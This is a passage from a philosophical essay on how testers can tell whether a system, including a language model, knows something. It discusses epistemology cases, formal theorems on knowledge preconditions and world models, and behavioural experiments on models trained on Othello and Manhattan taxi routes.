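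Hyman's defenders can answer in two ways. They can say that the driver does know it is a barn. Intuitions about this case are much less firm than those about Henry, and a person who sees a barn in good light has a very direct connection with it. Or they can accept that he doesn't know but deny that the barn's presence was his reason for stopping. A fact can cause somebody to do something without being their reason for doing it, as when a loud noise makes a person jump. This second answer is harder to accept, because the driver's belief was not a mere reflex and he would cite the barn if asked why he stopped. Campbell finds the barn objections unconvincing but leaves the defence to others, noting that Hyman replied to several objections in 2015.

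A tester can make some progress with the barn case by changing C. If C includes only the one real barn, the driver does as well as someone in ordinary countryside. If C includes every barn-shaped object in the district, he will often stop at a papier-mâché one and get wet, while someone who could tell real barns from imitations would not. So part of the difference between knowledge and lucky true belief can show up in performance, but only when the tester looks beyond p to nearby cases in which the subject could have gone wrong.

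Piccinini and Hetherington also treat knowledge as an ability, but they break it into parts. For them, knowing that p means knowing how to represent the fact that p, ground the representation in that fact, use it to guide action when needed, and store traces of it, and exercising this know-how. The clerk can represent, use and store the combination. If she lacks anything on this list, it is the grounding, because nothing about the safe in front of her helped put the number in her head. Removing information from a system and seeing whether it fails is a good way to test whether the system uses that information. It does not show whether the information is grounded, because the test starts with whatever information the system already has.

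Campbell is interested in a different kind of knowledge, which makes intentional action another candidate for a capacity that requires knowing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. On her view, someone who drinks her coffee without knowing that she is doing so is not drinking it intentionally. Campbell argues that this knowledge involves an intention and not a belief. If I think I'm drinking my coffee and find out it is yours, I put your cup down and pick up mine instead of just correcting my opinion and carrying on, because the mistake was in what I did.

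Many philosophers reject the claim that intentional action requires such knowledge. Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on a form to make ten carbon copies. He does not know whether he is making ten, but if he is, he is doing it intentionally. Campbell thinks such examples prove less than people suppose. Even if she is right, Anscombe's claim covers only facts about what the subject is doing, so it could not show that anyone knows that Paris is in France. A tester applying it to a machine would also first have to establish that the machine has intentions.

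### Being right to act on a belief

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) hold that people should treat p as a reason for acting only if they know that p. In one of their examples, a junior chef's boss has told him to take a cake out of the oven if it is done. If he takes it out without knowing whether it is done, he has behaved badly as a chef, even if the cake turns out to be perfect. They say the same of a prison guard who has orders to shoot only if a prisoner is escaping, and who shoots someone on a baseless hunch that happens to be true.

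Hawthorne and Stanley's best example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Someone offers a ticket holder a cent for her ticket. She reasons that she will lose, so the ticket is worth nothing and she should take the cent. Her belief that she will lose is 99.99 per cent likely to be true. But selling is absurd, because the ticket's chance at the first prize alone is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that she does not *know* she will lose, so she may not use this as a premise. Once she has read in the newspaper that another ticket won, taking the cent is sensible.

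Someone who knows from the newspaper that her lottery ticket lost should sell it for a cent, while someone who has only calculated the odds should keep hers, and a tester could observe the difference. But a gloomy person who feels certain that she will lose will also sell hers for a cent, whether or not she has read the newspaper. Her behaviour shows how confident she is. If she hasn't read the newspaper and does lose, she had a confident true belief without knowledge, and she acted as a knower would have.

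Many epistemologists would say that a justified belief is enough to make an action proper. Hawthorne and Stanley reply with the case of Hannah, whose husband goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes home from captivity, they say, he can fairly complain that she should not have remarried without knowing he was dead. Some readers will feel that Hannah did nothing wrong, and that her husband's complaint is really about his bad luck. But even if Hawthorne and Stanley are right, the case shows only what Hannah was entitled to do, since she was able to remarry without the knowledge, just as the chef was able to take out the cake.

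Hawthorne and Stanley do offer a definition that a tester can use, on which a choice *depends* on p when the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. Sunday deliveries on the far side of Mill Bridge depend on whether the bridge is closed. Weekday deliveries do not, so a program's success with them is no evidence of what it knows about Sundays. Orders like the chef's have a further advantage, because a tester can give many of them and vary whether the condition holds. A chef who acts on hunches is unlikely to be right about fifty cakes, even if he is right about one.

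Repetition of this kind tests the chef's method of finding out whether cakes are done. Evidence of knowledge beyond true belief has to come from such tests, which look at more than a single p. Suppose the delivery program has opening times for 50 bridges. If 49 are correct, it probably got them from a good source, and its entry for Mill Bridge is unlikely to be right by luck. If only 25 are correct, the Mill Bridge entry may well be right by luck. Yet the program relies on that entry equally in both cases, and deleting it causes the same number of failed deliveries.

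### Whether a language model can know anything

So far we have assumed that the subject has beliefs and asked what would turn them into knowledge. With language models, people disagree both about whether they have beliefs and about what would turn those beliefs into knowledge.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the most generous view, that systems such as ChatGPT believe, want and know things much as people do. They start from the everyday observation that a chatbot asked for the capital of Spain understands the question and answers it. They then argue that mental abilities come in clusters, since something that answers questions successfully normally does so because it knows the answers, and something that knows things has beliefs.

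Cappelen and Dever imagine an opponent, Adam, who agrees that Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, has answered his question correctly but denies that it knows Madrid is the capital of Spain. They think Adam will have trouble explaining how he finds out what anybody knows. Teachers give tests because right answers indicate knowledge. People who watch someone open a safe conclude that she knows the combination. If Adam accepts these inferences for people but rejects them for chatbots, he needs to give a reason. He also has no explanation for why Claude keeps getting answers right, so he has no good reason to consult it again.

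They say that the right answer is *evidence* of knowledge and does not constitute it, so they aren't much worried by imaginary machines that behave like us without having minds. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he may be innocent, but this bare possibility is no reason to stop suspecting him. A sceptic has to identify a specific feature that language models lack and show that knowledge requires it.

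This is a reasonable reply to somebody who thinks a chatbot's answers are flukes, but it does less to show that the chatbot has knowledge and not just true beliefs. Adam could say that Claude keeps answering correctly because it has a lot of correct information, and he could consult it for that reason, just as a traveller could sensibly hire the second guide to Larissa. The argument is stronger for a large body of answers than for a single one. One true belief may be lucky, but if a system answers thousands of unrelated questions correctly, something in the way it acquired its information must have tended to make it right. For philosophers who think that reliability turns true belief into knowledge, this is considerable support for the claim that the system knows things.

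Others hold that knowledge requires justification, and Cappelen and Dever consider the objection that a model has no senses, so it has no evidence and no justified beliefs. They suggest that ChatGPT's evidence that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia might be its own inclination to continue a text in a certain way. They think it is too simple to say that the model was told this in its training text, because it does not yet understand English during training, and because models also know things that were not in the text and reject things that were. Similarly, a native speaker feels at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, usually without being able to say why, and this feeling comes from long exposure to the language. If the feeling can be evidence for the speaker, perhaps the inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" can be evidence for the model. Cappelen and Dever admit that the differences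 between the feeling and the inclination might matter, and that the inclination may be evidence only in an extended sense.

Grammar differs from geography in a way that surely matters, because the way people speak largely determines what is grammatical in their language. A feeling trained on their speech can therefore hardly go wrong about grammar on a large scale. But the capital of Mongolia does not depend on what people write. If most of the training text had repeated a popular mistake about geography, the model would be as inclined towards the mistake as it now is towards the truth. Its inclinations are good evidence only on subjects where the text was mostly right, which a tester can check subject by subject by comparing the model's answers with a reliable source. A model could therefore know many facts of geography and, on some other subject, be right only occasionally and by luck.

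*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that Cappelen and Dever leave important questions unexplored, but accepts their starting point that traditional philosophical theories have assumptions about human beings built into them. For example, a definition of justification that mentions eyes and ears would rule out a language model without showing much about the model.

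The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul make a more modest proposal. They credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which a system gains by using next-word prediction as an instrument. They count a model's appropriate outputs as evidence that it has learned the structure of a task, but they leave open how far this amounts to the "worldly" knowledge that people have of objects and causes. Their position suits the counterfactual test well because it attributes knowledge on the basis of success in a particular range of tasks.

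In *LLMs don't know anything*, a short 2024 reply, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. They write that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. Both are tools, and the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They think the same is true of language models, which perform our tasks and have no tasks of their own. They also say the term "instrumental knowledge" is misleading, because psychologists use it for what an animal learns about the effects of its own actions, and guessing what comes next involves no such learning.

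Goddu and colleagues illustrate the last point with coloured lights on a wall. Someone who sees green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green will come next. She may still have no idea that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or that they would stop if somebody switched it off. In the researchers' view, no amount of prediction could give a system this second kind of understanding, which people develop by doing things and pursuing goals.

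Their example suggests a good test. A tester could ask what would happen to the lights if someone closed the shutters or cut the signal's power, using situations that the observer has never come across. If a system that had only learned to predict could answer many such questions, the claim that prediction cannot yield causal understanding would look doubtful. Goddu and colleagues would probably not accept the result, because they hold that a language model isn't an agent and so doesn't really *do* anything. This amounts to rejecting the first premise of the test, that S can do A, for every task. Their objection is convincing for the abacus, where a person moves every bead, but much less so for the delivery program, which chooses between routes while nobody is watching. We may well want to call that program a tool, but the bridge closure still affects what the trucks do through information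 inside the program.

An older form of scepticism is about belief. *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan's influential 2022 paper, denied that a bare language model really knows anything. Shanahan thinks the concept of belief applies to agents that interact with the world and can therefore check their beliefs against it, which a bare model cannot do. He thinks it becomes more appropriate to speak of belief when a model is part of a larger system that can use tools or take in images. A program that can look at Mill Bridge through a camera and correct its own entry is closer to believing that the bridge is closed than one that can only repeat the entry.

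If knowledge requires belief and a bare model has no beliefs, then no test could show that it knows anything. Campbell's account of Anscombe casts some doubt on the first premise, since it allows for knowledge without belief. But it replaces belief with intention, and someone who doubts that language models have beliefs will probably also doubt that they have intentions.

### Information, true belief or knowledge

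Whether a model knows something depends partly on how we define knowing, and Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists about five definitions. They also ask whether a model can really know that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. A person who believed that he plays there would normally expect him to live there. A system that can complete the sentence about his team but cannot say where he lives has some information about Messi, though it is doubtful whether it has a belief about him.

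Robert Stalnaker's theory of belief, which Cappelen and Dever quote, helps explain the doubt. On this theory, a belief that p is a disposition to do whatever would probably get the believer what she wants, supposing that p is true and that she is right about everything else she believes. The same belief can therefore lead to different actions when desires change. Somebody who believes that Mill Bridge is closed on Sundays will avoid it when she is in a hurry, and choose it when she wants to photograph an empty bridge. A single task with a fixed goal reveals only a small part of the disposition.

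If the conditional has good independent support, passing the test justifies the conclusion that the system has the information that p and can use it for the task in question. That support is really for a weaker conditional, "if S lacked the information that p, S could not do A". The guide to Larissa is not a counterexample to this conditional, because both guides have the information. This is also close to Stalnaker's view of knowledge as information that one can use to guide action. A tester can justifiably say that the system "knows" p in that sense, provided nobody takes it to mean that the system has good reasons or could not easily have been wrong.

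To call the information a true belief, the tester needs to see the system use it in a variety of tasks, for different goals, and in combination with other information the system has. For Shanahan's reasons, it would also help if the system could check p against the world and revise it if necessary. Passing a single test is far from enough, but passing a series of them could be, at least if a belief is the sort of disposition Stalnaker describes.

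Showing that a program has knowledge and not just true belief requires evidence beyond what the program can do. The typist's entry for Mill Bridge is correct only by luck, even if the program uses it to guide every Sunday delivery, applies it to any number of other goals and combines it with all its other information. To rule out luck, the tester has to find out how the program got its information and how often the same source is wrong.

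## Proofs that some tasks cannot be done without knowledge

If a task is defined precisely enough, it is sometimes possible to prove that nothing could do it without particular knowledge. The tester then has independent support for the second premise before running any trials.

### Knowing which action to take

Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, observed that most research on planning assumed an agent with complete knowledge of its situation. Real agents rarely have that, so before following a plan they must consider whether it is physically possible and whether they have the information it requires, and work out how to get any information they lack. Moore's theory expresses in logic what an agent must know to act and how acting changes what it knows.

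In Moore's approach, an agent can carry out the plan "dial the combination of the safe" only if it knows which action those words refer to, as the manager does and a stranger does not. The stranger could still follow a longer plan, such as "read the card in the drawer, then dial the number on it", because the first step supplies the knowledge needed for the second. *Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (Morgenstern, 1987) extended this work on what agents must know before they can act.

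This explains well why a combination safe requires knowledge when a safe with a key does not. But it builds the requirement into its account of what being able to carry out a plan means, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that a machine needs knowledge to do the same thing. To persuade them, we need a proof whose premises about the task don't mention knowledge.

### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

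Yoram Moses, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, found such a proof while studying distributed systems, which are groups of computers that work together by exchanging messages. Each computer has only partial information about the group. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016), Moses calls his result the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a condition must hold for an agent to perform an action, the agent must also *know* that it holds.

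In one of his examples, a bank designs its cash machines to pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine cannot reach the bank's computers, so it does not pay her. The bank's rule doesn't mention what the machine knows, but a machine that paid people without checking could pay someone without good credit. To follow the rule, the machine must therefore pay only when it knows that the customer's credit is good.

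The proof uses these definitions:

- A *run* is one complete history of the system, moment by moment. The tester fixes in advance which runs are possible.
- An agent's *local state* is the information it has available at a given moment for choosing what to do, such as the contents of its memory.
- Two moments, in the same run or in different ones, are *indistinguishable* to an agent if its local state is the same at both.
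- An agent *knows* p if p is true at every possible moment that it cannot distinguish from the present one. The present moment is one of these, so whatever an agent knows is true.
- A condition p is *necessary* for an action if p is true at every moment, in every possible run, when the agent performs the action.

Now suppose that p is necessary for some action, and that an agent nevertheless performs the action without knowing p.

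1. Since the agent doesn't know p, there is a possible moment at which its local state is exactly the same but p is false.
2. The agent's local state determines whether it performs the action. So it performs the action at that other moment too.
3. It therefore performs the action at a moment when p is false, which contradicts the assumption that p is necessary.

The agent therefore never performs the action without knowing p.

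Step 2 assumes that the agent's local state fully determines its actions. Moses calls such actions "conscious". Moses (2019), in *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination*, calls them "deterministic", which is a better name because they don't require awareness. The assumption fails in asynchronous systems, for example, where something outside the local state can make an agent wait an unpredictable time for its turn to act. The theorem as stated doesn't cover these systems, but Moses says that variants of it do, and that they also cover programs whose state leaves open what they do next.

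### Printing the largest number

Moses's main example is a row of four agents holding the numbers 75, 100, 80 and 90. Agent 1, which holds 75, must print the largest number in the row and nothing else. Agent 2 sends it the message "my number is 100."

Agent 1 now has the right answer, 100, but it must not print it yet. In a second row that is the same except that Agent 3 holds 150, Agent 1 could receive the same message and be in the same local state. If it printed 100 in the first row, it would also print 100 in the second, where the answer is 150. So Agent 1 does not know that 100 is the largest number, and it has to wait.

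What it is waiting for depends on how the other agents behave. Suppose each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received from its neighbour further along. A message of "100" from Agent 2 is then enough, because Agent 2 would have sent a larger number if Agent 3 or Agent 4 had one. The message would also be enough if no number could exceed 100. But even hearing all four numbers is not enough if there might be a fifth agent.

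An agent can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose all the agents start at once, a message takes one clock tick to travel between neighbours, and each agent forwards any number larger than those it has already sent. Agent 1 receives "100" at the first tick and then nothing. If it knows that no agent is more than three steps away, it can print 100 at the third tick, because a larger number would have arrived by then.

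If Agent 1 had printed 100 as soon as it received the message, it would have been right by luck, like the clerk with the card from the old safe. If the old safe had had a different combination, she would have dialled that one just as confidently and failed. If she must dial only when the number is right, and the possible runs include some in which the two combinations differ, she lacks the ability the task requires. By setting a task that allows no mistakes in any possible run, Moses's principle separates knowledge from lucky true belief, which removing information cannot do.

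The principle has stronger consequences when several agents must act together. Suppose a group of agents must all fire at the same moment, and only after one of them has received the order to fire. Each agent must know that somebody has received the order. Since nobody can fire unless everybody does, anything necessary for one agent to fire is necessary for all of them. So each agent must know that the others know about the order, and that the others know that everyone knows, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge, and Moses proves that agents need it whenever they must act simultaneously.

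### How little this kind of knowledge involves

A cash machine or a ten-line program can know things in Moses's sense, though he accepts that such a program has no soul or feelings. His definition describes an agent from the outside, by what its state guarantees about the world. He thinks it is useful mainly because it helps engineers see what information a program must obtain before it acts.

Even a light switch can count as knowing something. When a bedside lamp's switch is off, the lamp is unlit in every possible run, so the switch "knows" that the lamp is unlit. When the switch is on, it "knows" that the lamp is lit only if the bulb burns out in no possible run. What the switch knows therefore depends on which runs the tester counts as possible. Likewise, the manager does not know the safe's combination this morning if we include runs in which a thief changed it overnight, and the clerk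 does know it if we leave out every run in which the old safe and the new one have different combinations. The proof doesn't determine which runs to include, and it is easy to choose them so that the agent counts as knowing whatever we already thought it knew.

An agent also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, because a consequence is true wherever the original facts are. Moses points out that the definition ignores how hard it would be to compute what an agent knows. The product of 17 and 23 is 391 in every run, so even the light switch knows it. The principle is correct but useless for the truths of arithmetic, since everything already knows them under this definition. Stalnaker requires that a knower be able to use its information to guide action, which rules out the light switch because it performs no actions.

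The definition also explains why the proof covers machines of every design. The delivery program, when it had no opening times for Mill Bridge, copied the last human driver. If it sends a truck across only when the last driver crossed, and in every possible run it does so only when the bridge is open, then by Moses's definition it knows the bridge is open whenever it sends a truck across. If a tester deletes the program's opening times and a backup keeps it from ever making a mistake, the backup must also have given it knowledge. There can be no counterexample to the second premise, because any method reliable enough counts as knowing.

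The first premise is then hard to establish. The capacity in question is paying *only* people with good credit, and no number of trials can show that a machine will never break this rule. If it makes 1,000 payments without a mistake, and the trials are a fair sample, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that it makes mistakes on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of payments. Someone may be able to prove that a ten-line program never breaks the rule by reading its code, but nobody can do this for a large language model.

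### Systems that make mistakes

A weaker result holds for a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that 99 per cent of a cash machine's payments go to customers with good credit. At each payment, the probability that the customer has good credit depends on the machine's local state. It may be 99.9 per cent if the machine has just received the customer's balance, but only 80 per cent if the line to the bank is down. Averaged over all payments, these probabilities must come to 99 per cent, provided that nothing outside the machine's local state directs its payments towards customers with good credit.

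The machine can therefore make at most a tenth of its payments in states where the chance of good credit is 90 per cent or lower, because otherwise over 1 per cent of all its payments would be mistakes. So when a machine is nearly always right, its state at the time of acting must nearly always make p very likely. This result concerns information and falls well short of knowledge as philosophers understand it, but it applies to machines we can test.

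The result can mislead if p is usually true. If 99 per cent of the bank's customers have good credit, a machine that pays everybody is right 99 per cent of the time without any information about Alice in particular. If only half have good credit, a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time must be telling customers apart. The tester therefore has to compare the machine's success rate with the rate it could achieve while ignoring the individual case.

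### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

Moses's principle starts with a named fact. A more recent theorem concerns how much an agent must have learned about its surroundings in general if it can pursue many different goals. Researchers have long disagreed about this. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, much as the cruder go-kart gets round the course by bumping into walls. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that reacting in this way cannot be enough for an agent that can handle a wide enough range of goals.

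The agent acts in a world with a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, and the probability that this action leads to a given next state is called a transition probability. For example, if a robot pushes a sticky door, the door might open 30 per cent of the time. These probabilities never change, the agent can always see which state the world is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent has at least two actions to choose from and doesn't choose at random.

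A "world model" here means an estimate of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers have also used the phrase for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that a rule for choosing actions can itself be viewed as implicitly containing a model.

Each of the agent's goals is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine by completing a series of steps correctly, or to find an engineer and tell her the machine is broken. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

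Nobody expects the agent to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume a *regret bound*, which limits how much worse the agent does than the best possible agent:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0, the agent is as good as any agent could be. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. The bound applies to every goal up to a certain depth, though the proof uses only a small selection of them.

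The tester recovers the transition probabilities by giving the agent difficult choices. Suppose the tester wants to know how often the sticky door opens. The robot presses a green or a red button, then pushes the door ten times, going back to the closed door after each attempt. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The tester repeats this for different values of k and records only which button the robot presses.

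When k is 0, red is the better choice, because a door that opens 30 per cent of the time will probably open at least once in ten attempts. When k is 9, green is almost certain to succeed. A perfect agent switches from red to green at k = 3, because the door has a 38 per cent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 per cent chance of opening at most three times. From a switch at 3, the tester can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 pushes, the perfect agent switches at k = 30, which narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the tester can recover the whole model without looking inside the agent.

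An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the regret bound limits how far off it can be. If it presses green when red is *much* more likely to succeed, it breaks the bound. Richens and colleagues prove that the tester's estimate of a transition probability P satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest goal depth at which the agent satisfies the regret bound, and δ is the failure allowance in that bound. Each push of the door adds two sub-goals, one for returning and pushing and one for the result, and pressing the button adds one more. A goal with 100 pushes therefore has a depth of 201. For the sticky door, with P = 0.3, a perfect agent guarantees an estimate within 0.046 of the truth. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may be only a tenth as successful as the best possible one, the guarantee weakens to 0.145. But an agent that still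 meets this poor standard at a depth of 2,001 gets the guarantee back to 0.046. Even a bad agent must contain an accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals a fair fraction of the time.

The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If the door opens once in 1,000 attempts, the theorem guarantees only that the estimate from a perfect agent at depth 201 is within about 0.003 of the true probability, a margin three times as large as that probability. Such an agent could behave as though the door never opened.

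### Short-sighted agents

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only what happens next. Suppose each of the robot's goals is to be in one of a given set of states after its next action. To do this perfectly, it needs to know which action is most likely to reach those states, but not how likely. If pulling never opens the door, the robot will push whether pushing works 30 per cent of the time or 90 per cent.

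Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. If every action in a state had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the choices we see are compatible with any value of a given probability between 0 and 1. The robot at the sticky door is different because its goals require it to compare the chances of two long sequences of events, and those chances depend on the exact probability. This matters when choosing a task, because a system can be perfect at a task and still have very little information about it if the task only requires picking the better of two options.

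According to Richens and colleagues, the good regulator theorem of 1970 shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always does the same thing in the same state. It was supposed to prove the stronger claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. But a controller that did the same thing in every state would also satisfy the weaker claim, and it would contain no information about the system.

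### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on simulated agents. They generated random worlds, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. They used a simplified version of the procedure to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With the longest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most.

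All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not satisfy any useful regret bound. The procedure still worked well as long as their average performance on long goals was good, which suggests that the theorem's assumptions are stricter than necessary. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent can do without a model, because each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment does show that the procedure can recover such a model from the agent's choices, without access to the agent's estimates.

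### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose its actions at random, and it may be unable to see which state the world is in.

Random choice makes the model harder to recover. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red buttons succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, since one of the two outcomes has to happen. It satisfies the regret bound with δ = 0.5, even though its choices contain no information about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than 0.5. The tester then looks at which button the agent presses more often, and the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

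He also shows that simpler goals are enough, at least if the agent doesn't choose at random. The tester can offer a choice between two sequences, such as the door opening once or the door staying shut several times in a row. With the sticky door, a perfect agent will bet on the door opening once (a 30 per cent chance) over it staying shut four times in a row (24 per cent), but will bet on it staying shut three times in a row (34 per cent) over it opening once. These two choices place the door's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32.

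The result about agents that cannot see is stranger, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot can press a button and then wander at random, pushing whatever is in front of it. With no time limit, it will eventually have pushed the door as many times as the goal requires, though it can't tell when it has done so. Success depends only on which button it pressed at the start, and it needs the information about the door to press the right one reliably.

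Cifuentes explains that this happens because the tester defines the goals in terms of the real states of the world. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same to the agent, it could perform perfectly without any information about the transition probabilities. So what an agent must know to do a task can depend on whether the tester judges success by the state of the world or by what the agent observes.

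### Does the agent know what the tester can recover?

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's choices encode a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

There is a fairly good case that the robot has a belief about the door. If a person bet on "at most 30" but not on "at most 29" in a hundred pushes, we would conclude that she thought the door opened about 30 per cent of the time. We wouldn't need her to say so, or to have the number 0.3 in mind. The robot's information also guides its action in Stalnaker's sense, at least when it chooses between the buttons.

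But the robot might have nothing except a long table that lists which button to press for each goal. The tester could still recover the door's probability by finding where the table changes from red to green. However, the tester would be doing the arithmetic, and the robot might be unable to use the result for anything else, such as deciding whether to oil the hinges. The robot would be similar to Blockhead, the imaginary machine with a prepared reply for every question. A table that covered every goal up to a great depth would be impossibly large, so a real agent that satisfied the bound for all those goals would probably have a more compact way of using the information. This is a reasonable guess, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

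The two theorems also handle luck differently. Moses considers every possible run, so an agent that is right only by luck will go wrong in one of them. Richens and colleagues consider a single world. Suppose a designer guessed that the door opens 30 per cent of the time and built the robot accordingly. If the guess is correct, the robot satisfies the bound and the tester recovers an accurate probability, even though the same robot would press the wrong button for many values of k in a building where the door nearly always opens. Their theorem therefore shows that the agent has correct information about the world it is in, but not that it learned the information there or would have had different information elsewhere.

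Luck is a much less plausible explanation when the tester recovers many probabilities. Each simulated world had 100 state-action combinations with up to five possible outcomes each, and nobody could guess several hundred probabilities accurately. Either the agent learned them from experience or somebody who knew them built them in, and the tester can find out which by looking at how the agent was made.

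The procedure can also miss knowledge the agent has. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have an excellent model of its world but plan badly, and so fail to satisfy the regret bound. The theorem then guarantees nothing about what the tester can recover from the agent's choices. They suggest a variation that assumes the agent acts nearly optimally *by its own model* and uses the same procedure to recover that model. This would reveal false beliefs as well as true ones, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

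It would be very hard to test whether a language model knows that Paris is in France by applying either theorem directly. A tester would have to list every possible situation and show that the model never goes wrong, or describe the model's world as a finite set of states and measure its success at very long goals. But a tester can borrow the method of both proofs, which describe two situations that call for different behaviour and show that a system that behaves the same way in both must fail in at least one. For example, the tester can write pairs of conversations that differ in one fact and require different answers, then count how often the model gets both right.

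## Behavioural experiments on language models

A behavioural experiment gives a model tasks and records its answers without looking inside it. The results can mislead the tester, because a model may pass without knowing the fact being tested, or fail despite knowing it. To avoid crediting a model with knowledge it lacks, the tester has to think of ways to pass without that knowledge and choose a task in which they don't work.

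A language model can pass a test without the relevant knowledge in two common ways, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. One is contamination, where the training text contained the test questions or something similar. The other is reliance on shallow regularities, which are patterns that happen to go with right answers. Millière and Buckner recommend the precautions used in cognitive science, such as new material and carefully controlled comparisons. For example, a model that has learned English grammar should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". A model that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", would choose "is".

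Othello-GPT is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the game has far too many positions for the model to have memorised them, yet the model usually makes legal moves. This rules out memorisation, but a crude rule of thumb might also produce legal moves most of the time.

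Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a program can predict legal moves almost perfectly without any information about the board. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal prediction in more than 99 per cent of positions, because every column that isn't full is a legal choice. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that a program keeps track of the board.

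### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the models learned to predict the next turn. They never saw a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. (A third, which learned from slightly altered shortest routes, did about as well as the first.)

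The researchers then asked for routes between pairs of places that had not appeared together in training. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the routes were valid, and 97 per cent of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. Most people would conclude that a driver who could do this knew the map.

But a driver who knows the map can also cope with a detour. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal turn picked at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination:

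| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, shortest-route model | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Valid routes, random-walk model | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route model failed almost immediately. Its earlier success was therefore poor evidence that it knew the map, because it could find ordinary routes without what it needed to recover from a wrong turn.

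The random-walk model did much better, but it did poorly on another test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns are possible afterwards, so a model that has learned the map should accept the same continuations for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10. The researchers also tried to draw a map that fit the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A map drawn from correct routes, with random mistakes added at the same rate as the model's, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that even this model was far from recovering the street map.

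Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, came to a different conclusion after examining the random-walk model's activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy that the taxi was there. To check that the model used this information, they changed the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that led to the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and did so in 8 per cent of trials when they used random intersections instead.

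According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model has a good map but sometimes loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation, so when the signal for the current intersection is weak, the model can confuse it with another. This happens mainly when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, a situation that often follows detours but hardly ever arose in training. In the test with two routes to the same intersection, the activations correctly identified the intersection in all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, including 94 that the model failed, so its errors arose after the two routes met.

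When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. The improvement supports their explanation, but the intervention also gives the model its location, so a tester has to count it as part of the circumstances C. More than a quarter of the rides still failed, so either the intervention only partly fixes the problem or something else also goes wrong.

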